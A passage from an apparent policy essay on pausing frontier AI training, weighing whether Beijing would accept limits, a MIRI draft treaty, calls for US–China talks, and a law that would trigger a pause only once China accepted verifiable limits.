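That reply is correct about 1963, but it makes the outcome depend on what Beijing wants, and Beijing has not offered to limit its own frontier AI companies. Chinese citizens cannot vote the government out or form an independent movement to change its mind. They still have some influence, since Beijing abandoned its strict Covid controls within weeks of street protests in November 2022, though the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering. Those controls confined people to their homes, and training frontier models does nothing comparable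 to anyone in China, so similar protests over AI are unlikely without a serious accident.

Chinese leaders would have to be persuaded in other ways, by their own scientists, by incidents or by an American offer. An American movement could press Washington to make such an offer, and the MIRI text already contains a draft treaty, though no government has adopted it. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked in September for urgent talks with China on safety rules and testing, and Fithian wants Washington to stop the training of new frontier models immediately and negotiate an international deal with Beijing.

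If American companies stopped before a deal was reached, Beijing would have less reason to make concessions to get one. A law could instead authorise a pause that started only when China accepted the same limits and inspectors could check them. Such a law would not slow anyone down during the talks, which is a serious drawback for people who think there is little time left. But it would let an American politician support a halt without defending falling behind China.
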